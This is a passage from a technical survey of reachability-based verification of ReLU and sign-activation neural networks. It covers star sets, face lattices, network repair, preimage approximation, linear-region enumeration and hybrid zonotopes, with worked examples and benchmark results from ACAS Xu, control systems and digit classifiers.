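An over-approximate star adds a new variable for each relaxed neuron, so a point α in the star can pair an input with an output that the network doesn't produce for it. In the running example, α₃ and α₄ stand for the outputs of the two hidden neurons, and the unsafe part of the star satisfies α₃ + α₄ ≥ 1.5. One of its points is α = (0, 0, 1, 1). The first two entries give the input (0, 0), but the network's output there is 0. The star includes this point because the triangles allow each hidden neuron to output 1 when its actual output is 0.

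The program could eliminate α₃ and α₄ and keep every input for which some combination of their values is unsafe. That leaves all inputs with x₁ ≥ −0.5, which is 75 per cent of the square instead of 14 per cent. This set contains every unsafe input, so the other quarter of the square is safe, but it does not show which of the remaining inputs are unsafe.

*Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability* (Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes how to search an approximate star for a real violation in NNV. The program draws random points from the unsafe part of the star, keeps only the entries that belong to the original input, and runs the network on each resulting input. If 50 draws produce no unsafe output, the program returns "unknown".

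### The same bookkeeping with vertices

Methods that store vertices need an explicit record of where each piece came from. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* calls this record a transformation tuple, (R, M, m). R is a part of the input polytope, and the piece's current values are Mx + m for x in R.

A layer with weights W and biases b changes M to WM and m to Wm + b, and leaves R unchanged. To cut the piece at neuron i, the program cuts R along the hyperplane Mᵢx + mᵢ = 0 in the input space, where Mᵢ is row i of M. The neuron's input is zero on this hyperplane. On the side where the neuron is off, the program sets Mᵢ and mᵢ to zero. At the end, it rewrites an unsafe half-space a·y ≤ g as the input condition (aM)x ≤ g − a·m and cuts R once more to separate the unsafe inputs from the safe ones.

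The algebra is the same as for a star with α = x, but the program gets the corners of the unsafe region directly. In the running example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) has outputs 0, 2 and 2 at those corners. The output reaches 1.5 three quarters of the way along each edge from (0, 0), so the cut creates the corners (0.75, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.75) of the trapezoid. A star would give the same trapezoid as a list of inequalities, and finding its corners would take a further computation.

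For ACAS Xu network 1,2, which violates property 2, the face-lattice program found an unsafe input set made up of 104 polytopes. The number of pieces can be far larger, and StarV found 80,621 unsafe pieces for network 1,6.

### Repairing a network

Yang and colleagues use the unsafe input set to retrain a network until it obeys its rules. Ordinary adversarial training searches for individual bad inputs and may miss whole regions of them. Their method works from the complete set:

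1. It computes the unsafe input set for every property.
2. It takes the corners of each piece as examples.
3. It replaces the network's output at each corner by the nearest safe output, plus a small margin.
4. It adds the corrected examples to the training data, retrains the network and returns to step 1.

The loop stops when no unsafe inputs remain and the accuracy is above a chosen threshold. In the running example, the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have output 2, so the program would add them to the training data with a target just below 1.5.

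Yang and colleagues justify using corners by arguing that the output that needs the largest correction always occurs at one. This is true if a single inequality describes the unsafe set. With several inequalities, as in both of their tests, that output may lie in the middle of a piece, just as the point of a square farthest from its edges is the centre. This flaw can slow the repair but cannot produce a false proof, because each round ends with a new exact analysis. However, the loop is not guaranteed to end.

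The first test used the 45 HorizontalCAS networks with three properties each. Eleven networks violated at least one property, and the method repaired all of them in 2 to 14 rounds. Nine took less than a minute, and the slowest took 18 minutes. Accuracy changed by −0.3 to +2.3 percentage points. Fixing a violation of one property never caused a violation of another, probably because the properties cover encounters that are far apart in the input space.

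The experiment shows that the method can enforce a rule, but these repairs may not have made the networks any safer. All three properties require that "clear of conflict", the advisory that no turn is needed, does not have the lowest score. This is sensible in ACAS Xu when an intruder is close and straight ahead, because ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score. But according to the paper, HorizontalCAS chooses the advisory with the highest score. In that system, the properties only prevent "clear of conflict" from being ranked last, which is where it should be in such an encounter.

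The second test used controllers that land a simulated rocket on a barge, each with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs. The controllers had learned by trial and error, so there was no set of correct answers to extend. The program started new training runs from the corners of the unsafe regions and penalised every unsafe action. It tried to repair three controllers five times each, and all 15 attempts succeeded, in 2 to 6 rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward changed by between −17 and +9 per cent. Fixing one of the two properties sometimes broke the other, because they cover neighbouring situations that call for opposite actions.

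Discarding safe pieces early made the analysis of the rocket controllers 3.6 to 6.8 times as fast, but made almost no difference on HorizontalCAS, where most analyses took only a few seconds anyway. The group's open-source tool Veritex implements both the reachability analysis and the repair.

### Networks with sign activations

The theorem holds for any activation function that is affine on each piece, not just ReLU, because α then keeps its meaning. Ivashchenko and colleagues apply it to binary neural networks, which suit small devices because they replace ReLU with the sign function. This function returns 1 for inputs of zero or more and −1 otherwise.

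For the sign function, the exact step splits a star at an unstable neuron as it does for ReLU. In both halves it sets row i of V to zero, and it sets entry i of the centre to 1 in one half and −1 in the other. The predicate still records which inputs belong to each half, so the unsafe input set follows as before. An LP includes the boundary in both halves, but the sign function jumps there, so a program should run the network on any counterexample that lies on a boundary.

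After the first complete layer of sign neurons, every row of V is zero and each star's image is a single point. In a feed-forward network, the later layers then receive constant inputs from each star, so they never split a star again, and each piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

This helps to explain why depth did little harm in the experiments. On five feed-forward digit classifiers with 220 to 1,220 neurons, the exact star method settled every test image, in about 1 to 6 seconds on average. On the smallest network, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, averaged 1,809 seconds to prove an image robust at a noise level of 1, compared with 0.8 seconds for exact stars. The star method's time hardly rose with the noise, which implies that few neurons in the first sign layer can have changed sign, even at the highest noise level. With 784 inputs, the number of pieces would have exploded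 if many neurons had been unstable.

Convolutional networks were much harder. On a benchmark of four such networks, the exact method ran out of time and memory. The approximate method settled only 10 to 15 per cent of the digit images and 57 to 66 per cent of the colour images. A competing tool, EEVBNN, settled all of them, but it solves an easier problem because it rounds the inputs to finitely many values.

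### Approximating the set from inside and outside

The preimage of an output set is the set of all inputs that a function maps into it. The unsafe input set is the preimage of the set of unsafe outputs, restricted to the inputs of interest. When the exact preimage has too many pieces, a program can bound it between two simpler sets. The inner approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, and the outer approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly other inputs.

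*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both. It bounds each unstable ReLU from above by the upper side of its triangle and from below by a line sz, where z is the neuron's input and the slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. Working backwards from the output, it combines these lines into two linear functions of the network's input, L(x) and U(x), with L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x). For the rule f(x) ≥ 1.5, the preimage contains every input with L(x) ≥ 1.5 and none with U(x) < 1.5.

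In the running example, slopes of 1 give L(x) = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, so the inner approximation is the strip x₁ ≥ 0.75. The upper function U(x) = x₁ + 2 gives the outer approximation x₁ ≥ −0.5, the same as the single star does. Splitting at a neuron makes that neuron exact and brings the areas of both approximations closer to the true area of 0.5625.

| Neurons split | Area of inner approximation | Area of outer approximation |
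|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 3 |
| first | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| both | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

PREMAP tunes the slopes to make the inner set as large as possible, or the outer set as small as possible. At each step, it splits the region where the gap between the approximation and the preimage is largest, using a neuron that divides the region into two parts of similar size. It estimates all these volumes from random samples. The samples only guide the search, so a poor estimate may slow the program but cannot put a wrong input into the inner set. For networks with few inputs, PREMAP can halve the range of an input instead of splitting at a neuron.

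The user can stop at any time and keep two valid approximations. If the program splits at every unstable neuron, the result becomes exact, so the program can eventually decide whether at least a given share of the inputs obeys a rule. An outer approximation cannot prove this, because it may include inputs that break the rule. The proof requires the exact volume of the inner polytopes, which is hard to compute in many dimensions. Estimating the volume by sampling gives only a statistical answer.

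Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an exact preimage method by Matoba and Fleuret on a parking task with two inputs and 20 ReLUs. The exact method took 53 minutes on average and produced 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered about 95 per cent of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. The comparison is weak evidence about exact methods in general, since the face-lattice program computed all 16,760 pieces of a network with two inputs and 500 ReLUs in 25 seconds.

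The advantage is more convincing on networks that exact methods cannot finish analysing. The table gives results for inner approximations with a target coverage of 75 per cent of the preimage. For the digit classifier, the preimage is the set of altered images that the network still classifies correctly.

| Network and input set | Hidden layers | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
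| Cartpole controller | 2 × 64 | 66 | 76% | 31 s |
| Dubinsrejoin controller | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75% | 590 s |
| Digit classifier, every pixel changes by up to 0.09 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |
| Digit classifier, any 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 6 × 100 | 678 | 43% | 514 s |
| Digit classifier, any 8 × 7 patch in a corner | 6 × 100 | 954 | 21% | 677 s |

By comparison, exact star-set computation on a smaller digit classifier ran out of memory when each pixel could change by more than 0.0058. Raising the per-pixel limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of a 784-dimensional box by about 10⁵². Patches are difficult because each pixel in a patch can take any value, which makes many neurons unstable.

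High estimated coverage does not prove that a network is safe. In one digit-classification case, the verifier α,β-CROWN reached its time limit without an answer, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered an estimated 100 per cent of the input set, based on samples. A small region of misclassified images could still lie outside the polytopes, and the samples would probably miss it.

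*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to convolutional networks, which had too many ReLUs for the original. Its program, PREMAP2, computes tighter bounds, uses a better rule for choosing neurons and skips slow optimisation where it can. It was at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks and finished three times as many of the non-trivial patch cases within the time limit. Users can also give some inputs more weight than others, for example to compare how a network treats different groups of people. PREMAP2 still estimates the volume of the preimage by sampling, so it reports a confidence interval for it.

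## Enumerating linear regions directly in the input space

Star and vertex methods build each linear region by cutting the input set at one neuron after another. A program can also compute a complete region from a single input, cross its boundary into the next region, and continue until it has covered the whole input set. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, use this approach to analyse ReLU networks in robots and aircraft. A longer version (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) adds a correctness proof and several control problems.

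### From one input to one region

The program runs the network on an input that does not lie on a region boundary and records the activation pattern. This pattern determines the region's affine function y = Mx + m and the inequalities that define the region.

An ACAS Xu region starts with 310 inequalities, but usually only about ten of them define its facets. The program has to find these because only facets lead to neighbouring regions. After deleting duplicates, it tests each inequality aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ by maximising aᵢ·x subject to all the others. If the maximum is at most bᵢ, the others imply the inequality, and the program deletes it.

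This can take 310 LPs for a single region. The program can avoid many of them by finding the smallest box around the region, which takes two LPs per input, and discarding every inequality that holds on the whole box. Vincent and Schwager report that this can remove up to 90 per cent of the redundant inequalities.

### Which neurons flip at a facet

At a facet, the input to some neuron is zero. In the simplest case, the program flips that neuron's activation state and leaves the others unchanged. Neuron inputs change continuously, so any that are strictly positive or negative at a point on the facet keep their sign just across it.

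Flipping one neuron is not enough if several have zero input along the whole facet. Suppose the first layer contains neurons p and q, with inputs x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. In the second layer, neuron r receives the output of p, and neuron s receives the sum of both outputs. The table shows what happens when the program crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 from the negative side.

| Neuron | Input before crossing | Input after crossing | State |
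|---|---|---|---|
| p | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | off, then on |
| q | −x₁ − x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ | on, then off |
| r | 0 | x₁ + x₂ | off, then on |
| s | −x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | on throughout |

If the program flipped only p, the new pattern would require both x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and −x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Only points on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 satisfy both, so the program would miss the region beyond it.

Vincent and Schwager prove that a neuron can change state across a facet only if its input is zero along the whole facet. The program goes through these neurons layer by layer, since a flip in one layer changes the formulas in later ones. For each neuron, it recomputes the input and chooses the state that is correct on the new side, or off if the input is now zero throughout the new region.

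The 2020 algorithm uses a simpler rule that flips every such neuron unless its new input is zero everywhere. That rule would wrongly turn s off, while the 2022 theorem gives the right state.

Gaines and Bi avoid the issue by assuming that no such coincidences occur, so that exactly one neuron flips at each facet. This assumption holds for almost all choices of weights, but Vincent and Schwager found that coincidences are not unusual in practice.

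### The walk over the running example

In the two-neuron network, the program might start at the input (0.5, 0), where both neurons are on. Six inequalities define the region, two from the neurons and four from the square. Three of them are redundant, which leaves x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ 1. The last is an edge of the input set, so the program doesn't cross it. Crossing the other two facets leads to the bottom and top triangles, which the program adds to a waiting list.

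| Region processed | Across x₁ + x₂ = 0 | Across x₁ − x₂ = 0 | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| right (on, on) | bottom | top | bottom, top |
| bottom (off, on) | right | left | left |
| top (on, off) | left | right | none |
| left (off, off) | top | bottom | none |

The right and left triangles touch only at the centre, so they are not neighbours, but the program still reaches the left triangle through the bottom one. In general, the program can reach every region through neighbours because the input set is convex. A straight line between points in two regions stays inside the set, and moving one end slightly makes the line avoid the places where facets meet. The line then crosses one facet at a time, and the program can follow the same route.

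If the rule forbids outputs of 1.5 or more, the first region contains a violation, so the program can stop after checking one of the four regions.

### What the walk gains and costs

Each region is final as soon as the program computes it, so a user who runs out of time still has a valid partial result. The program can also move finished regions to disk and keep only their activation patterns in memory, which it needs to avoid processing a region twice. An ACAS Xu pattern takes 300 bits, or about 38 bytes, while a star can take 15 kilobytes. If property 9 has 338,600 regions, their patterns would fit in 13 megabytes.

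Vincent and Schwager contrast this with layer-by-layer methods, which they say must finish the whole computation before returning a verdict. However, nnenum's depth-first search also stops at the first violation, and it doesn't need a list of visited regions because its splits never produce the same region twice.

The walk also produces a graph that shows which regions are neighbours, which a splitting tree does not directly provide. Gaines and Bi used such graphs to measure how many facets separate the two most distant regions. In networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, this number was only about 71, although the networks had 5 million regions on average. They also proved that it is at most (m + 1)^ℓ for ℓ layers of at most m neurons, regardless of the number of inputs.

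The LPs that find each region's facets take the most computation. A splitting method shares its early cuts among many regions, whereas the walk analyses every region from scratch. Vincent and Schwager compared the two approaches on property 3 of ACAS Xu, running each program on one core.

| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,7 | unsafe | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 2.15 s | 0.70 s |
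| 1,8 | unsafe | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 4.32 s | 1.49 s |
| 3,8 | safe | 19.72 s | 9.35 s | 231.28 s | 40.13 s |
| 5,6 | safe | 31.92 s | 17.28 s | 366.39 s | 54.07 s |

On the safe networks, RPM took about twice as long as the face-lattice program. On the unsafe ones it was hundreds of times as fast, but it finished in a hundredth of a second, which is enough time to enumerate only a few regions. The violation must have been in or near the starting region, and simple random testing might have found it just as quickly.

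### Systems that move over time

A network can also model a dynamical system by taking its current state and returning the next one. Joining T copies end to end gives a single network, so the same program can compute where the system will be after T steps. It can also work backwards from a target set to find the states that reach it, just as exact methods recover the unsafe input set.

Vincent and Schwager computed both forward and backward reachable sets for a learned model of a damped pendulum. The network for one time step had 12 neurons, so chaining 50 steps together required 600. Every state that started within 90 degrees of rest, with a speed of at most 90 degrees per second, was within the same limits after 50 steps. The backward analysis revealed an error in the model. Only starting positions on one side led to a small target around the rest position, although a real pendulum behaves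 the same way on both sides.

The 2022 paper computes regions of attraction, which are sets of states from which a system settles at a particular equilibrium. The program finds equilibria by solving x = Mx + m in each linear region. An equilibrium is stable if it lies inside its linear region and every eigenvalue of M has magnitude below 1. The program then finds a small polytope around the stable equilibrium from which the system always converges, and works backwards to find more and more states that lead into that polytope.

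| System | State and control inputs | Regions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum, 50 steps | 2 | 2,781 | reachable set | 87 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, 10 steps | 2 | 33,946 | region of attraction | 16 min, or 1 min with the shortcut below |
| Pendulum with a motor | 3 | 217 | control invariant set of 958 polytopes | 10 h |
| Taxiing aircraft | 2 | 93,298 | two regions of attraction, 13,805 polytopes in total | 44 h to find the regions |

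A control invariant set contains states from which some choice of control can keep the system in the set forever. For the motorised pendulum, this set has three separate parts, so no single convex set could describe it accurately. RPM supplied the 217 regions, and the Multi-Parametric Toolbox computed the invariant set from them.

The aircraft steers along a runway using camera images. Vincent and Schwager combined the controller with an image-generating network and a model of the aircraft's motion. The combined network has only two inputs, the distance from the centreline and the heading error. The guarantee therefore applies to generated images and may not hold for real ones. Enumeration took about 1.7 seconds per region.

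### When a shorter backward search is complete

For the oscillator, the program visited 2,735 of the 33,946 regions because it crossed facets only from regions that contained part of the target's preimage. This finds the whole preimage if the preimage is connected and the search starts inside it, but it can miss disconnected pieces.

For example, take y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) for x between −3 and 3, and let the target be y ≥ 1. The preimage consists of the intervals [−3, −2] and [2, 3]. A search that starts in the right region then examines the middle region, from −1 to 1, where y is 0. It stops there and never finds the left interval.

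If the network's function is a homeomorphism, meaning it is continuous and has a continuous inverse, then the preimage of a connected set is connected, so the shortcut is guaranteed to find all of it. If the input set is only a box, the target must also lie inside the box's image, because otherwise the edges of the box could cut the preimage into separate pieces.

To test whether a network with n inputs and n outputs is a homeomorphism, the program computes the determinant of the top-left r × r block of M in every region, for each r from 1 to n. For each r, the determinants must be nonzero and have the same sign in all regions. This test requires a full enumeration, which could cancel out the time the shortcut saves. But a composition of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism, so checking the oscillator's 248 one-step regions was enough to justify the shortcut for ten steps. The aircraft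 network also passed the test, although neither network was trained to be a homeomorphism.

### Faster enumeration

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) enumerates regions in parallel. It first finds the regions that the first layer creates, then searches inside each one separately for second-layer regions, and so on. No region can appear in two of these searches, so the processor cores do not need a shared list of visited regions. The Quickhull algorithm finds all the facets and vertices of a region together, replacing the separate LP for each neuron. Yarbrough and colleagues expect Quickhull to work best with few inputs, and LPs to become the better choice as the number of inputs grows.

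Hyperlyve enumerated the 39,835 regions of an ACAS Xu network in 8 seconds, compared with 350 seconds for RPM and 1,212 seconds for Gaines and Bi's program, Relucent. The paper's headline speedup of more than 150 times is relative to Relucent, and the speedup over RPM is about 44 times. The computer had 64 cores, which probably explains much of the difference. Hyperlyve also enumerated 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs in 16 minutes, while the other two programs reached their one-hour limit.

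RPM returned wrong results on two networks where many boundaries meet at one point. The 2022 theorem covers such networks, so the cause is probably rounding error or a bug in the code.

Yarbrough and colleagues use the regions to check Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at an equilibrium, because it is zero there, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every trajectory. If a ReLU network represents the function, the function's slope is constant in each region, so checking one region is much simpler than checking the whole input set at once. For a two-joint robot arm, Hyperlyve finished in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN reached its one-hour limit. Both checks excluded a box extending a millionth of a unit in each direction around the equilibrium.

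### Lines and planes of inputs

Exact analysis is much easier when only one or two directions of the input space matter. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) computes every linear piece of a network along a line segment or on a flat polygon of inputs. It works layer by layer and stores each polygon as an ordered list of corners. Consecutive corners form the edges, so the program needs no face lattice, and a cut crosses at most two edges.

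Restricting the computation to a low-dimensional slice of the input space makes larger networks manageable, because the slice contains far fewer pieces than the full space. For three convolutional image classifiers, SyReNN took on average about 0.2, 1.8 and 6.2 seconds per line. The pieces along a line can be used to compute integrated gradients, which measure how much each pixel contributed to a classification by adding up the network's gradient along a line between two images. The gradient is constant on each piece, so the exact answer is a finite sum. Comparison with the exact values showed that the usual sampling methods were too inaccurate, which led to a change in the official software.

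On ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed the aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading, and varied the intruder's position. Each of eight such two-dimensional slices had between 30,769 and 38,965 linear regions, which SyReNN found in 10 to 13 seconds on 16 cores. DeepPoly took 128 to 153 seconds to approximate the same advisory maps with 10,000 cells. The exact map showed that the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" was not symmetrical.

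A result for a plane applies only to inputs in that plane, and checking many planes still leaves most of a five-dimensional input set unchecked. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried slices with more dimensions, but keeping track of all the faces took too much computation.

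## Storing all the pieces in one set with binary variables

Star sets, face lattices and region walks treat each piece of the reachable set as a separate object. A hybrid zonotope stores the whole union as one object by including some variables that can only be −1 or 1. Each choice of values for these variables selects one piece. *Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) introduced the representation for systems that combine continuous motion with switches and logical rules, where the number of pieces can also grow exponentially.

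### The definition

A hybrid zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope, c + Gξ, with linear equations and a vector β of binary variables:

{c + Gξ + Hβ : Aξ + Kβ = r, −1 ≤ ξⱼ ≤ 1, βⱼ = −1 or 1}.

The columns of G are the continuous generators, and the columns of H are the binary generators. For example, with one coordinate and no equations, ξ + 2β describes the two separate intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3].

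For any fixed β, the terms Hβ and Kβ are constants, so the set is a zonotope constrained by linear equations, which is a polytope. A hybrid zonotope with k binary variables is therefore a union of up to 2ᵏ polytopes. These pieces can have different shapes because β changes the equations as well as the centre. A piece is empty if its equations have no solution, which is why three binary variables give seven pieces instead of eight in one of Bird and colleagues' examples.

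An affine map changes only c, G and H. To intersect two hybrid zonotopes, a program keeps the variables and equations of both and adds equations that require both to give the same point. To cut a set with an inequality, it adds one continuous slack variable, which turns the inequality into an equation.

### One ReLU as a hybrid zonotope

The graph of h = ReLU(z) over the interval [−a, a] consists of two line segments. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, obtain it by intersecting a parallelogram with two shifted copies of itself. One binary variable selects the copy. After simplification, their encoding is

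z = (a/2)(ξ₁ + ξ₂)
h = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁)
ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ξ₃ − ξ₄ = 2β
ξ₁ − ξ₃ = β − 1

If β = 1, the last equation gives ξ₁ = ξ₃, and the one before it becomes ξ₂ − ξ₄ = 2. Since both variables lie between −1 and 1, ξ₂ = 1 and ξ₄ = −1. Then z and h both equal (a/2)(1 + ξ₁), which runs from 0 to a, so the neuron is on. If β = −1, the last equation forces ξ₁ = −1 and ξ₃ = 1. Then h = 0, while z = (a/2)(ξ₂ − 1) runs from −a to 0, so the neuron is off.

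The number a must be at least as large as any value the neuron can receive. If it is too small, the set leaves out some inputs without warning, and a proof based on it could miss a violation.

### From one neuron to a network

A program builds a layer of n neurons in four steps:

1. It applies the weights and biases to the set that leaves the previous layer.
2. It places the graphs of the n ReLUs side by side, which gives a set of pairs (z, h) with n binary variables.
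3. It intersects this set with the result of step 1, which adds one equation per neuron to make the values of z agree.
4. It drops the coordinates z and keeps h.

The variables that describe the input stay in the set throughout, as α does in a star. The program can therefore stack the input x and the output y to obtain the graph of the entire network. This graph does not depend on a particular input set. To analyse a new input set, the program intersects the graph with that set and keeps the y coordinates.

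Ortiz and colleagues' encoding adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations per neuron. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, join the two line segments directly and add six continuous variables, one binary variable and five equations per neuron. The size of both encodings grows linearly with the number of neurons.

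*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses an earlier encoding that splits the whole set at each neuron, as the exact star algorithm does, and then rejoins the halves. A join keeps the variables of both halves and adds a binary variable to choose between them, so k binary variables become 2k + 1. After N neurons, there can be 2ᴺ − 1 binary variables. The 2023 encodings avoid this growth because they join only the two segments of a single ReLU.

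For an ACAS Xu network, the linear encoding has 1,205 continuous variables, 300 binary variables and 900 equations. Its coefficients take about 11 megabytes even if the program stores all the zeros, while the explicit stars for property 9 take between 0.5 and 5 gigabytes. The MATLAB toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023) builds this representation automatically from a network's weights.

### The running example with two binary variables

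In the two-neuron network, the neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, both between −2 and 2, so a = 2 is large enough. With ξ₁ to ξ₄ for the first neuron and ξ₅ to ξ₈ for the second, the equations are

x₁ + x₂ = ξ₁ + ξ₂, ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ξ₃ − ξ₄ = 2β₁, ξ₁ − ξ₃ = β₁ − 1
x₁ − x₂ = ξ₅ + ξ₆, ξ₅ + ξ₆ − ξ₇ − ξ₈ = 2β₂, ξ₅ − ξ₇ = β₂ − 1

and the output is y = 2 + ξ₁ + ξ₅. The two binary variables select the four familiar pieces.

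| β₁ | β₂ | Piece of the input square | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right triangle | 2x₁ |
| 1 | −1 | top triangle | x₁ + x₂ |
| −1 | 1 | bottom triangle | x₁ − x₂ |
| −1 | −1 | left triangle | 0 |

This takes more space than four small stars. But a third neuron would add only five variables and three equations, while the number of stars could grow from four to seven.

### Where the exponential cost went

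Finding the largest output of a star takes one LP, but for a hybrid zonotope it takes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables can take only discrete values. Testing whether a hybrid zonotope is empty also takes an MILP. The solver finds the smallest t for which the equations have a solution with every ξⱼ between −t and t, and the set is non-empty exactly when this t is at most 1. MILPs are NP-hard in general, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

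A solver usually uses branch and bound. It first lets each βⱼ take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the problem into an LP. For a single ReLU, this replaces the two segments with exactly the triangle relaxation. If the rule in the running example forbids outputs of 2.5 or more, the relaxed maximum of 3 is too high to prove that the rule holds, so the solver branches on β₁ and then, where β₁ = 1, on β₂. It ends with the same three pieces as nnenum.

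Setting a larger than necessary makes the search harder. With a = 100, the encoding is still exact, but the upper side of each triangle rises and the relaxed maximum increases from 3 to 101. Zhang and colleagues set the limits to 400 in one experiment where the state variables never exceed 40. Later programs compute separate limits for each neuron.

Most combinations of binary values are impossible, as are most activation patterns. Ortiz and colleagues found the first three counts below, and Zhang and colleagues found the last.

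| Set | Binary variables | Combinations | Non-empty pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating cos x₁ + sin x₂ | 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 829 |
| Small controller | 12 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Same controller over five time steps, from a small square | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| Learned pendulum, five steps backwards | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 31 |

A solver can exploit this, but it has to determine which combinations are possible. Plotting the set or listing its pieces requires finding every possible combination. Bird and colleagues therefore recommend the representation for analyses that never convert it to a list. The verifier PyRAT includes hybrid zonotopes, but *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that they currently work only on small networks because the MILPs are so difficult to solve.

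The number of inputs matters less than the number of neurons, since an extra input adds only a continuous variable. Ortiz and colleagues analysed a network that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, with 784 inputs but only 10 ReLUs. Their set had 824 continuous variables and 10 binary ones, which was small enough for them to compute exact output ranges. The network classified 99.5 per cent of its test images correctly. But when every pixel could vary around the average image by about 0.3 of its standard deviation, the output range already included wrong answers.

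### Control loops

Hybrid zonotopes suit control loops because each time step adds the same number of variables. A controller with N neurons adds N binary variables per step, however many pieces it creates. For NNV's cruise-control example, with 100 ReLUs and 50 steps, the set would have 5,000 binary variables. A set of that size is easy to store, but answering a question about the last step could be very hard.

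Zhang and Xu's 2022 experiments used small controllers. One controlled a double integrator, a standard model of an object whose acceleration the controller sets. The table gives the time to compute two steps from a starting set made of two separate squares, and how much larger the result was than the true set.

| Method | Time | Excess size |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.146 s | none |
| List of polytopes, also exact | 0.312 s | none |
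| Bounds from LPs | 0.032 s | 334% |
| Bounds from LPs, starting set divided | 2.3 s | 23% |
| Semidefinite programming | 109 s | 79% |
| Semidefinite programming, starting set divided | 5,223 s | 33% |

Checking the result against a star-shaped unsafe region took 0.016 seconds with one MILP per step and 0.063 seconds with many LPs for the list of polytopes. The two checks used different commercial solvers, so the difference may not come from the representation. The experiment also covered only two time steps, which is little evidence of how the MILPs scale.

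The graph of the controller can be used to compute reachable sets both forward and backward in time. For a linear plant, the states that reach a target set T in one step are those x for which some u satisfies both Ax + Bu ∈ T and (x, u) in the graph. This is another intersection, so the result is again a hybrid zonotope. Two extra ReLUs per control can represent the limits on real controls exactly. For instance, to keep u between −1 and 1, the network outputs ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − u)) − 1.

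Zhang and colleagues applied this to a double integrator whose controller had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Their program built the backward sets of an unsafe region for five steps in 0.007 seconds. Gurobi then took 0.560 seconds to prove that none of them intersected the starting set. Two methods that over-approximate the backward sets raised a false alarm.

They also repeated Vincent and Schwager's pendulum analysis, which uses a 12-neuron model. They computed 50 backward sets in 0.891 seconds, while RPM took 69.8 seconds. These times cover constructing the sets but not using them afterwards. RPM produces an explicit list of polytopes, whereas the hybrid zonotopes for the last step leave a solver with 600 binary variables to handle.

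The method stays exact only if the plant is piecewise linear. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) and *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) enclose a nonlinear plant's behaviour in a slightly larger set. The method can also handle controllers other than neural networks. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) represents a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, using binary variables to record which of the problem's constraints are active.

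### Making the set smaller

Some variables can be removed without changing the set. If two continuous variables have parallel columns in both G and A, one variable can replace them. Bird and colleagues store the possible combinations of binary values in a tree, which they use to remove redundant binary variables. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, but identifying one requires a range for the neuron. Computing exact ranges would take two MILPs per neuron, so *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses CROWN, a fast method that computes linear bounds. The resulting ranges may be wider than the true ones, but the encoding is exact over any range that contains the true one.

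Their program handles recurrent networks in a control loop and lets the user cap the number of binary variables. It ranks the unstable neurons of all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles, encodes those with the largest triangles exactly, and relaxes the rest. Raising the cap can only shrink the computed set, which becomes exact when every unstable neuron has a binary variable. Relaxing a neuron makes its binary variable continuous, so the set takes as much memory as before, but the MILP is easier to solve.

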